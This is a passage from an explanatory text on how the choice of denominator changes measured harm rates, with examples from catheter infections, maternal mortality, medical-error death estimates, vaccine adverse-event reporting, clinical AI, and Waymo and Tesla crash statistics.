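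Bacteria can travel along a urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, so the chance of infection grows with each day the catheter stays in. Hospitals therefore count infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. CalHQ (2026), in a safety guide for Californian hospitals, still lists this rate among the nationally recognised measures, and sample code from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, calculates it the same way.

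Taking out catheters that patients don't need helps prevent these infections, but it also shrinks the denominator. The table shows an invented hospital before and after a programme to do this.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 20 | 14 |
| Catheter-days | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Patient-days | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 4.0 | 2.8 |

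Infections fell by 30 per cent while the rate per catheter-day rose by 40 per cent, which can happen without any patient being in more danger. Suppose the staff took catheters out of the healthier patients, who had accounted for 6 infections in 5,000 catheter-days, or 1.2 per 1,000. The sicker patients had 14 infections in 5,000 catheter-days both before and after, or 2.8 per 1,000. The overall rate rose from 2.0 to 2.8 per 1,000 only because it no longer included the healthier patients. The rate rises whenever infections fall by a smaller percentage than catheter-days.

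A hospital could also exploit this in reverse, much as the air force bombs rubble to lower its deaths per strike. If the hospital fitted catheters to more healthy patients, adding 5,000 catheter-days, it would cause about 6 more infections, but its rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.7 per 1,000 catheter-days.

The paradox has happened in a group of Illinois hospitals that set out to use fewer catheters. Wright, Kharasch and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, measured infections before and after the effort began. Catheter-days fell from 36 to 28 per 100 patient-days. Infections per 10,000 patient-days fell from 28.2 to 23.2, a drop that chance would rarely produce. Infections per 1,000 catheter-days rose from 7.79 to 8.28, an increase that could be due to chance. Hospital units that cut catheter use the most tended to have the largest increases in that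 rate. Wright and colleagues concluded that this standard measure may hide a successful programme and reward hospitals that make no effort to use fewer catheters.

To find out how often the rate per catheter-day might rise while infections fall, Fakih, Greene and colleagues (2011), in *Introducing a population-based outcome measure to evaluate the effect of interventions*, simulated 100 programmes with a wide range of effects on catheter use and on infection risk. Infections fell in 93 of them, but the rate per catheter-day rose in 25 of those 93 (27 per cent). Both rates fell in the other 68, and the rate per patient-day always fell by more. The 27 per cent depends on the effects the team chose to simulate, so it isn't a forecast for real hospitals. Fakih and colleagues proposed that hospitals calculate infections per 10,000 patient-days, which they called the population rate, alongside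 the standard rate per catheter-day.

Catheter-days are still a sensible unit for some purposes. An intensive care unit, where most patients need a catheter, will have more infections per patient-day than a maternity ward even if its nurses are more careful. Dividing by catheter-days makes the comparison fairer and shows a head nurse how safely the staff insert and look after the catheters they use.

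Patient-days can mislead too. Suppose the invented hospital had also started sending healthy patients home sooner, which cut its patient-days from 50,000 to 35,000. Its 14 infections would then come to 4.0 per 10,000 patient-days, the same as the old rate, even though six fewer people fell ill.

In a later review, *Beyond Infection*, Fakih, Gould and colleagues (2015) recommended also reporting catheter-days divided by patient-days, which measures exposure. They argued that the standard definition of an infection matches poorly with what doctors see in patients, and that a catheter can do harm without causing an infection. In the invented hospital, the ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and multiplying it by the rate per catheter-day gives the rate per patient-day. Publishing all three figures would show that patients had half as much exposure to catheters and that the remaining exposure was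 riskier on average.

### Deaths per birth and deaths per woman

Public health has two standard measures of deaths from pregnancy and childbirth, and their names are easy to confuse. The maternal mortality ratio is maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. The maternal mortality rate is maternal deaths per 100,000 women of childbearing age, usually 15 to 49, per year. According to WHO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025), the ratio captures the risk of death in a single pregnancy, while the rate captures both that risk and how many pregnancies women have. The two fit the same identity as targets and strikes:

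deaths per woman = births per woman × deaths per birth

Suppose a hypothetical country has one million women of childbearing age. In one scenario the government improves emergency care for women in labour, and in another it makes contraception easier to get.

| | Births | Maternal deaths | Ratio, per 100,000 births | Rate, per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | 300 | 300 | 30 |
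| Better emergency care | 100,000 | 225 | 225 | 22.5 |
| More contraception | 75,000 | 225 | 300 | 22.5 |

Each policy saves 75 women. A government judged by the ratio gets credit only for the emergency care, while one judged by the rate gets equal credit for both policies. If the women who started using contraception were mostly young and healthy, the ratio would rise for the same reason as the rate per catheter-day. The United Nations' global target, fewer than 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030, uses the ratio.

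In practice, contraception usually lowers the ratio somewhat as well. *Contraceptive use and maternal mortality in Indonesia* explains that family planning reduces both the number of pregnancies and the share that are high-risk, whereas skilled care at birth and emergency treatment reduce the danger to women who are already pregnant.

The gap between the two measures was large in Nepal. *An Appraisal of the Maternal Mortality Decline in Nepal* (Hussein, Bell and colleagues, 2011) compares national surveys centred on 1993 and 2003. The ratio fell 48 per cent, from 539 to 281 per 100,000 live births, and the rate fell 62 per cent, from 87 to 33 per 100,000 women. Over roughly the same decade, the average number of births per woman dropped from 4.6 to 3.1. The ratio is therefore the better measure of what Nepal's midwives achieved, but it still overstates their contribution, since Hussein and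 colleagues attribute part of its fall to fewer mothers at the extremes of age and fewer women having many children.

These figures are uncertain. The later survey found 39 maternal deaths, and the 95 per cent interval for the fall in the ratio runs from 91 to 507. The surveys also missed some deaths. Hussein and colleagues thought a decline since 1993 was likely but couldn't say how large it was or what had caused it. Births attended by a health professional had doubled, but they explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratio across the eight districts studied. Fertility explained 61 per cent of the variation in the rate and 11 per cent of the variation in the ratio.

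*Scaling Up Family Planning to Reduce Maternal and Child Mortality* projects a similar contrast for South Africa. In its model, expanding contraception along with care for mothers and children lowers the ratio by 22 per cent and the rate by 43 per cent between 2014 and 2030.

For an individual woman, the most useful figure may be the lifetime risk, which is the chance that a 15-year-old girl will eventually die from pregnancy or childbirth. It combines the ratio with the number of children she can expect to have. UNICEF's *Maternal mortality declined by 40 per cent between 2000 and 2023* puts it at 1 in 66 in low-income countries and about 1 in 8,000 in high-income ones. A risk per pregnancy understates the danger to a woman who has six pregnancies, just as a false alert rate per face understates the risk of a false alert for someone who walks past the cameras every day.

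Worldwide, the maternal mortality ratio fell from 328 to 197 deaths per 100,000 live births between 2000 and 2023, and annual maternal deaths fell from 443,000 to 260,000. Both fell by a similar proportion, about 40 per cent, because the number of births hardly changed (the figures imply about 135 million in 2000 and 132 million in 2023).

### Excess deaths, attributable deaths and years of life lost

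Total harm has no denominator, but a researcher still has to decide which deaths to count. Public health has three common ways to decide.

One way to measure the deaths an event caused is to estimate excess deaths, those above the expected number, as the Iraq surveys did. Nobody has to judge why any particular person died, which makes the method useful when doctors are overwhelmed or records are poor. The result depends on the baseline. If 11,500 people died in a region where the average for recent years was 10,000, the excess is 1,500. If deaths had been rising as the population aged, so that 10,400 was the better forecast, the excess is 1,100. The estimate is also a net figure, because any lives the event saved offset some of the deaths it caused.

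Tracking total deaths works badly for detecting small harms. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) reports that annual deaths in American hospitals varied between 715,000 and 776,000 from 2000 to 2010. If faulty diagnostic software killed 1,000 patients a year across the country, the increase would be too small to notice in the total.

Attributable deaths are those that researchers assign to a particular cause. One way to estimate them is to compare people who were exposed to the cause with people who weren't. If 80 of 1,000 exposed patients die and 50 of 1,000 similar unexposed patients die, researchers attribute 30 deaths to the exposure, though they can't identify which 30. The estimate is wrong if the two groups had different risks of dying to begin with. Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite an analysis of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that patients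 often catch in hospital. Patients who caught it already had an 8.0 per cent risk of dying from their other illnesses, against 1.8 per cent for those who never did. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore attribute to the infection about 62 deaths per 1,000 infected patients that it didn't cause.

Researchers sometimes have to settle what counts as a cause by assumption. The UN's estimates of maternal deaths include deaths from illnesses that pregnancy made worse. For 2020 to 2022, WHO explains, the statisticians first estimated what the maternal mortality ratio would have been without the pandemic, then added deaths from COVID-19. They counted every COVID-19 death among pregnant or recently pregnant women, assuming that pregnancy had aggravated the disease in each case. For AIDS, they count 30 per cent of such deaths, an assumption they made after reviewing the available studies.

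Deaths attributed to different causes can't safely be added together, because several causes may be necessary for the same death and, as Shojania and Dixon-Woods put it, "the patient can only die once". Suppose 100 patients die after both a missed diagnosis and a wrong dose, and either mistake alone would have been harmless. Eliminating either mistake would have saved all 100, so adding the deaths attributable to each gives 200 deaths among 100 patients.

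Years of life lost counts each death as the number of years the person could otherwise have expected to live. In the South African model, extra family planning prevents the deaths of 600 mothers and 5,900 children in 2030. The mothers gain 16,200 years of life, or 27 each, and the children gain 354,000, or 60 each. Mothers are 9 per cent of the lives saved but only 4 per cent of the years gained. The measure distinguishes a death that came a week early from one that came fifty years early. It also gives less weight to killing an old person than to killing a young one, which many people find objectionable.

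### How many patients die from medical error?

Estimates of how many people medical error kills in American hospitals each year started at 44,000 to 98,000, rose to about 251,000 and then fell to about 22,000. Most of the difference comes from how researchers decided whether an error had caused a death and whether the death was preventable.

An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the illness. *Medical adverse events in the US 2018 mortality data* distinguishes adverse events from medical errors, such as carrying out a plan wrongly or choosing the wrong plan. If a patient with no history of allergy has a severe reaction to penicillin, that is an adverse event but not an error. If the allergy was in the patient's notes, giving the penicillin was also an error.

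The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) made patient safety a public issue in the United States. It extrapolated from two reviews of hospital records, one in New York and one in Colorado and Utah, to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997. The Colorado and Utah study yielded an estimate of at least 44,000 deaths a year from medical errors, and the New York study yielded as many as 98,000. Adverse events were somewhat more common in New York (3.7 per cent of admissions) than in Colorado and Utah (2.9 per cent), but this difference explains only a small part of the gap between the estimates.

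*How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000), a review of the evidence behind the report, confirmed the rates of adverse events but not the number of deaths. The original studies did not define a preventable adverse event, and nobody had formally tested whether reviewers' judgements of preventability were reliable. The estimate of preventable deaths depends heavily on those judgements. The New York study implied about 180,000 deaths a year from medical care. If 51 per cent were preventable, that is about 92,000. Lucian Leape, one of the study's leaders, later argued for 78 per cent, which is about 140,000.

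The estimate of 251,454 deaths from medical error comes from *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US* (Makary and Daniel, 2016). Makary and Daniel averaged the death rates from four reports and applied the average to all US hospital admissions in 2013. They ranked medical error third because only heart disease and cancer killed more people. They thought the true number was higher, because the reports covered only hospital patients and only errors that appeared in the records.

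Shojania and Dixon-Woods argue that the estimate is very likely wrong, and their case is strong. Three of the four reports rest on only 14, 12 and 9 deaths. The nine deaths came from 795 admissions to three hospitals, a rate of 1.13 per cent, which Makary and Daniel scaled up to more than 400,000 deaths a year. Each of the nine therefore stands for about 44,000 deaths. Sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 180,000 to 760,000 deaths a year, and the upper figure exceeds annual deaths from all causes in American hospitals.

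The patients were also unrepresentative. The report with 12 deaths covered people on Medicare, most of whom are over 65. The birth of a baby is the most common reason for a hospital stay in the United States, accounting for about a tenth of stays, and very few of those mothers are on Medicare. Multiplying elderly patients' risk of death by a number of admissions that includes healthy mothers and newborns is bound to overestimate deaths.

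The larger problem is deciding whether an error caused a death. The reports with 14, 12 and 9 deaths were designed to count injuries and had no stated method for deciding whether an injury had killed the patient. Shojania and Dixon-Woods give the example of a patient dying of sepsis who gets a rash from an antibiotic that had caused an allergic reaction before. Doctors change the drug, and a week later the patient dies of organ failure. The error was preventable, but it probably didn't cause the death.

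The alternative is to use deaths as the denominator. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) combined eight studies in which doctors reviewed the records of patients who died in hospital and judged whether each death was preventable. The studies covered 12,503 deaths, and the pooled share judged preventable was 3.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 4.1). Applying that share to all deaths in American hospitals gives about 22,165 preventable deaths a year. Up to about 7,150 of those patients could otherwise have expected to live for more than three months.

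| Estimate | What reviewers examined | Deaths a year | Share of about 700,000 hospital deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | Admissions | 44,000–98,000 | 6–14% |
| Makary | Mostly admissions | 251,454 | 36% |
| Rodwin and colleagues | Deaths | 22,165 | 3% |

The choice of denominator helped to hide how implausible the estimate of 251,454 deaths was. It is about 0.7 per cent of admissions, which sounds believable, but more than a third of hospital deaths. Doctors would surely have noticed if a third of the patients who died in their hospital had died of a mistake. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, quote earlier estimates in both forms: 0.1 to 0.7 per cent of admissions and 6 to 27 per cent of deaths.

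The estimate of 22,165 has weaknesses too. It is also an extrapolation, because none of the eight studies was American (they came from Britain, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada). Reviewers looking at the same records agreed only moderately, and they counted a death as preventable only if they thought the chance of preventing it was above 50 per cent. If 100 patients who died had each had a 30 per cent chance of surviving with better care, about 30 of them died needlessly, but none would count. As Makary and Daniel object, a review of records also can't find an error that nobody wrote down. Shojania separately estimates that about 5 per cent of hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. The true figure is probably in the tens of thousands, above 22,165 but far below 251,454.

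Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make the problem look smaller still. About 15,000 of the 22,165 patients had less than three months to live, so together they lost at most about 3,750 years. If the other 7,150 lost ten years each (an invented average), they lost 71,500 years in total. Neither measure includes patients who were injured and survived. Shojania and Dixon-Woods worry that arguing about deaths draws attention away from drug errors and pressure ulcers, which rarely kill but cause a great deal of suffering.

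### What a list of reports can show

Some safety systems collect reports of harm but don't record how many people were exposed. In the United States, anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination to VAERS, which CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run. The FDA's database for medical devices, MAUDE, holds mandatory reports of deaths and serious injuries from manufacturers and hospitals, along with voluntary reports. Both databases miss many events and include some that the vaccine or device didn't cause. One device failure may also appear twice if the hospital and the manufacturer each report it. Dividing the reports by the number of doses or devices sold would not give the risk of harm, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

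The databases can still show that something is wrong. Analysts compare the mix of reports for one product with the mix for others, usually with the proportional reporting ratio. This is the share of a product's reports that mention a given problem, divided by the same share for all other products.

| | Reports of seizures | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 40 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
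| All other vaccines | 250 | 50,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 4, since seizures make up four times as large a share of reports for the new vaccine. That is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the new vaccine makes seizures four times as likely. If the vaccine caused fewer sore arms, so that people filed 1,000 reports instead of 2,000, the ratio would double to 8 with no more seizures. The method can also miss a danger. A vaccine that caused ten times as many problems of every kind would have the same mix of reports as the others, and a ratio of 1. News coverage can also create a signal, if parents who have read about seizures start reporting them.

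A few reports can be enough to act on when the problem is rare and serious. In 1999, VAERS received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants who had been given RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. CDC recommended that doctors stop using it while researchers investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it a few months later. The reports could not show how large the risk was, but later studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants estimated it at about one in 10,000.

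The CDC now has a separate system that links vaccination records to the medical records of millions of patients, so researchers can check a signal from VAERS against a real denominator. Medical devices, including the AI software that the FDA regulates as devices, have no equally complete record of use. AI incident databases also lack such a record.

### Three denominators for clinical AI

Hospitals use AI to read scans, predict which patients are deteriorating and suggest treatments. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that health care is the hardest case for measuring AI harm, because the stakes are highest and AI affects care at several levels at once. Hospitals already track adverse events, but no major regulator has a method for turning those counts into rates. Santoro considers three possible denominators.

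- A model output is any prediction, risk score or warning that the software produces, whether or not a clinician sees it.
- An AI-assisted decision is one in which the software makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it.
- A patient encounter involving AI is any visit or stay during which an AI system was active in any way.

Suppose a hospital has software that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis throughout the day. In this invented example, the software covers 5,000 stays in a year, produces 1,000,000 scores and prompts 20,000 decisions, and investigators link it to 10 injuries.

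| Denominator | Count | Injuries per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 20,000 | 50 |
| Patient encounters | 5,000 | 200 |

The rate per output would suit an engineer comparing two versions of the software, provided both calculate scores equally often. It is also the easiest rate to dilute, because a vendor could halve it by having the software update every half hour instead of every hour, without changing any patient's care. Santoro adds that a single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and that hospital record systems can't trace which of them contributed to an injury.

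Dividing harms by the number of AI-assisted decisions ties the rate to the moment when AI affects care. Most record systems don't currently mark which decisions AI informed, but Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Even then, the denominator would leave out cases where the software gives no warning. If it gives a patient with sepsis a low score and no warning appears, clinicians have nothing to respond to, so no AI-assisted decision is counted, although this may be the software's most dangerous mistake.

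Encounters do include that patient, and hospitals can estimate the number of encounters from data they already have. But a stay in which AI drafted a discharge letter counts the same as one in which it chose the treatment, so the rate per encounter will fall as hospitals add AI to routine paperwork.

The catheter paradox can happen here too. Suppose the hospital switches off its least useful warnings, and AI-assisted decisions fall from 20,000 to 8,000 and injuries from 10 to 6. Injuries per 100,000 decisions rise from 50 to 75, while injuries per 100,000 encounters fall from 200 to 120. A hospital that reported only the rate per decision would have a reason to leave those warnings on.

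Santoro says that each denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible, but doesn't explain those theories. One reading is that a rate per output measures the developer's product, a rate per decision measures how clinicians and software work together, and a rate per encounter measures the hospital that chose to install the software. None of these rates shows whether AI caused the injuries. Santoro points out that establishing that requires a controlled comparison with patients whose clinicians worked without AI.

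Whichever unit regulators choose, Santoro wants them to require separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. An overall rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 invented stays were by patients from a majority group and 500 by patients from a minority, with five injuries in each group. The overall rate is 2 per 1,000 stays, but the rate is 1.1 for the majority and 10 for the minority. If both groups faced the same risk, five or more of the ten injuries would fall in the minority group only about once in 600 times.

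Most real breakdowns would be much less clear. With five ethnic groups, two genders, three kinds of insurance and ten types of care, a hospital would have 300 categories for its 10 injuries, and nearly all the categories would be empty. Similarly, Hussein and colleagues could not estimate the ratio for towns or for the mountains in Nepal because there were too few maternal deaths. Santoro's proposal would need many hospitals to pool their data using the same denominator. American rules on clinical AI mostly require developers and hospitals to disclose information, such as what data trained a model, and in April 2026 the federal health department was proposing to cut some of those disclosures.

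## Harm per mile: automated vehicles

A car's odometer records its exposure in miles, whereas a hospital has to reconstruct which patients its software affected. Governments estimate how far people drive in each city and on each kind of road, and police have recorded crashes for decades. Automated and human drivers do the same job in the same places, and researchers can measure both in miles. Targeting software and clinical AI have no comparison nearly as good.

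The weakness of harm per mile is that the companies hold the mileage data. American companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes but not how far the vehicles drove, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with no human driver, publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or nothing.

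### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's count, because human drivers cover so many miles that random variation in their rate has little effect.

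| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |

These are crashes, not people, and the federal reports behind the figures record only the worst injury in each crash.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

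IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Rise of the machines* (2026). They studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on two crashes. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended each other, a difference that could be due to chance.

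The estimates for smaller breakdowns are much less certain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, based on only two crashes. Its rate of collisions with cyclists was 19 per cent higher, but with only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

### Building the human baseline

Waymo can't use the national crash rate as its baseline, because its cars drive on particular streets in particular cities. The table shows the main steps of its method for an invented county, where police recorded 4,000 injury crashes in 5 billion miles of driving.

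| Step | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Divide all the crashes by all the miles | 0.8 |
| Leave out freeways (1,000 crashes and 2 billion miles) | 1.0 |
| Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes (1.8 per crash) | 1.8 |
| Give more weight to the streets where the robotaxis drive | 2.6 |
| Correct for crashes that nobody reported to the police | 3.9 |

Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. It also leaves out trucks and other vehicles that aren't passenger cars.

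A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human figure has to count crashed cars too, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed car per 100 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles, which would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

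Location matters because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. In the invented county, human drivers do a third of their miles downtown, where the crash rate is 3.0, and the rest in the suburbs, where it is 1.2. Their overall rate is 1.8. Robotaxis do 80 per cent of their miles downtown, and human drivers with that mix would have a rate of 2.6.

The last step relies on an NHTSA estimate that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. It divides the number of police-reported injury crashes by 0.68, the same method used to correct an undercount of deaths. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit the cities where its cars drive.

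Each adjustment has a good reason, but together they raise the constructed baseline almost fivefold, so critics are right to check them one by one. In San Francisco, for example, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS team used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not reweight it towards the streets Waymo uses.

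The two teams also give different injury rates for Waymo's cars in San Francisco, 0.67 from Waymo and 0.31 from the IIHS, partly because the IIHS team left out the most minor crashes. Waymo's figures give a 90 per cent reduction compared with human drivers, and the IIHS figures give 76 per cent. A deliberately harsh comparison of Waymo's higher rate for its cars with the lower IIHS rate for human drivers still puts Waymo 47 per cent lower.

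Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare because crashes are defined differently in the two sets of data. Until June 2025, automated vehicle companies had to report any contact that caused damage, however slight. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Its main comparison avoids the problem by counting only crashes in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 per cent of 736 crashes across all companies. Waymo had 64 of these, including 39 maybes. Counting the maybes was the cautious choice, because without them Waymo's rate would have been 88 per cent lower than the human rate.

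Counting tows can overstate the severity of automated vehicle crashes, because companies tow a car whose sensors have stopped working even if a person could have driven it home. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

The baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether its streets are getting safer. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver needs a different baseline, but Waymo says no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers well enough to provide one.

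### Why deaths need more miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet has very few. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 330,541 crashes with non-fatal injuries and 4,895 fatal ones, or about 68 to 1. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, average drivers would have had about 74 injury crashes but only 1.1 fatal ones.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in those miles. If the expected number of events is *m*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*). A fleet of average human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so it would have a 33 per cent chance of having none.

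The chance of seeing no events falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3. This gives a simple upper limit for any system that has not yet caused a given harm:

upper 95% bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ miles driven

For 50 million miles, the upper bound is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The human rate in the same places was 2.2, so Waymo's record up to the end of 2024 was compatible with its cars being nearly three times as deadly as human drivers, or far safer. Showing that they were safer would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

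Waymo passed that distance in 2025, but it still publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The rule of three applies only when there have been no fatal crashes. With one, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. In 271 million miles, one fatal crash would put the upper bound at 1.7 per 100 million miles, below the human rate, and two would put it at 2.3, just above. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, it would have about a one-in-three chance of two or more fatal crashes in that distance.

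### Miles, trips, hours and residents

In a hypothetical city of one million people, robotaxis replace human drivers. They are cheap, so people travel more. They also drive empty between passengers, and the extra traffic slows everyone down.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Trips | 500 million | 800 million |
| Hours on the road | 200 million | 500 million |
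| Deaths | 50 | 60 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Deaths per 100 million trips | 10 | 7.5 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours | 25 | 12 |
| Deaths per 100,000 residents | 5 | 6 |

Deaths per mile fall by 40 per cent, but deaths per resident rise by 20 per cent. Deaths per trip fall by only 25 per cent, because each trip now involves 2.5 empty miles as well as 10 with a passenger. For someone choosing how to get home, the rate per trip is the better guide, since it includes the risk from the empty miles. The rate per hour falls the most, but partly because traffic jams make trips take longer.

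Waymo miscalculates when it argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before its service could cause a net increase in crashes. Its injury crash rate is 18 per cent of the human rate, so if robotaxis replaced all human driving, miles would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel the benefit. But if robotaxis only added miles without replacing any human driving, injuries would rise with every mile. Robotaxis break even on injuries when every 100 miles they drive replace 18 human-driven miles. They probably replace far more than that when they carry people who would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi, but not when they carry people who would have taken the train.

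Empty cars also affect the numerator, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Among the more serious crashes of all driverless operators, Jang found an injury in 14 per cent of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between automated and human crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain the whole result, but they may still explain part of the fall in injuries. That part benefits the city but doesn't make a passenger safer.

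### Disengagements and crash reports

For years, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their miles and their disengagements, the moments when the software gave up control or the test driver took over. Journalists and companies could easily divide one by the other and rank the results. Miles are a sound denominator here, but a disengagement isn't a harm. A nervous test driver who takes over early may prevent a crash and still make the company's rate worse. Lin and colleagues add that companies chose their own routes and vehicles, and that the reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The state's motor vehicle department says the reports record each company's activity and aren't comparisons between companies. California has since adopted rules that require broader safety reporting.

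Since 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports from companies with automated vehicles under its federal Standing General Order, but it doesn't collect their mileage under the order. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reported incidents with injury or damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. To calculate a rate for 2025, they had to estimate the industry's miles from Waymo's market share, which they put at 49 per cent on one measure and 68 per cent on another. Averaging the two shares gave them about 187 million miles, or 5.5 incidents per million miles. The rate would be roughly 4.6 using the lower share alone and 6.3 using the higher.

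Incidents per mile probably fell even though reports nearly doubled, unless other companies cut their driving sharply. Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and roughly 120 million in 2025, based on the running total of 170.7 million quoted in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Some of the fall is due to a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes how it combined reports made under the old and new rules.

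Raw totals also count some crashes more than once. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and found 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and two firms may report the same crash. Rates can also mislead when the incidents and the miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that its own rate divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

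The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Most reports about these systems concern Tesla. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet.

### Tesla's miles per crash

In its safety report for the third quarter of 2024, Tesla claimed one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The rate was one per 1.29 million miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot and about one per 670,000 miles for all American vehicles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Autopilot made driving more than ten times as safe as the national average.

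The comparison between Tesla and the national average uses two definitions of a crash. Tesla counts a crash when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, whereas the national figure comes from crashes that police recorded, many of them without an airbag deployment. Waymo's baselines for human drivers give a rough idea of the difference. In the cities where Waymo operates, an airbag deploys in a human driver's own car about once every 940,000 miles, while police nationally record a crashed vehicle about once every 300,000 miles.

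Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot removes that problem but doesn't account for differences in the roads they use. Drivers mostly use Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose every car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles and 30 per cent of other miles are on freeways, the overall rates are 0.65 and 1.55 crashes per million miles. Autopilot appears to more than halve the crash rate, even though it has no effect in this example. The transport researcher Noah Goodall found a similar effect in earlier Tesla figures, where a 43 per cent advantage for Autopilot shrank to 10 per cent after he adjusted for freeway driving.

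A human driver was also supervising throughout, so Tesla's figure can't show how often the software would crash alone.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives fifteen recommendations, in three groups of five, for studies that compare automated vehicles' crashes with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

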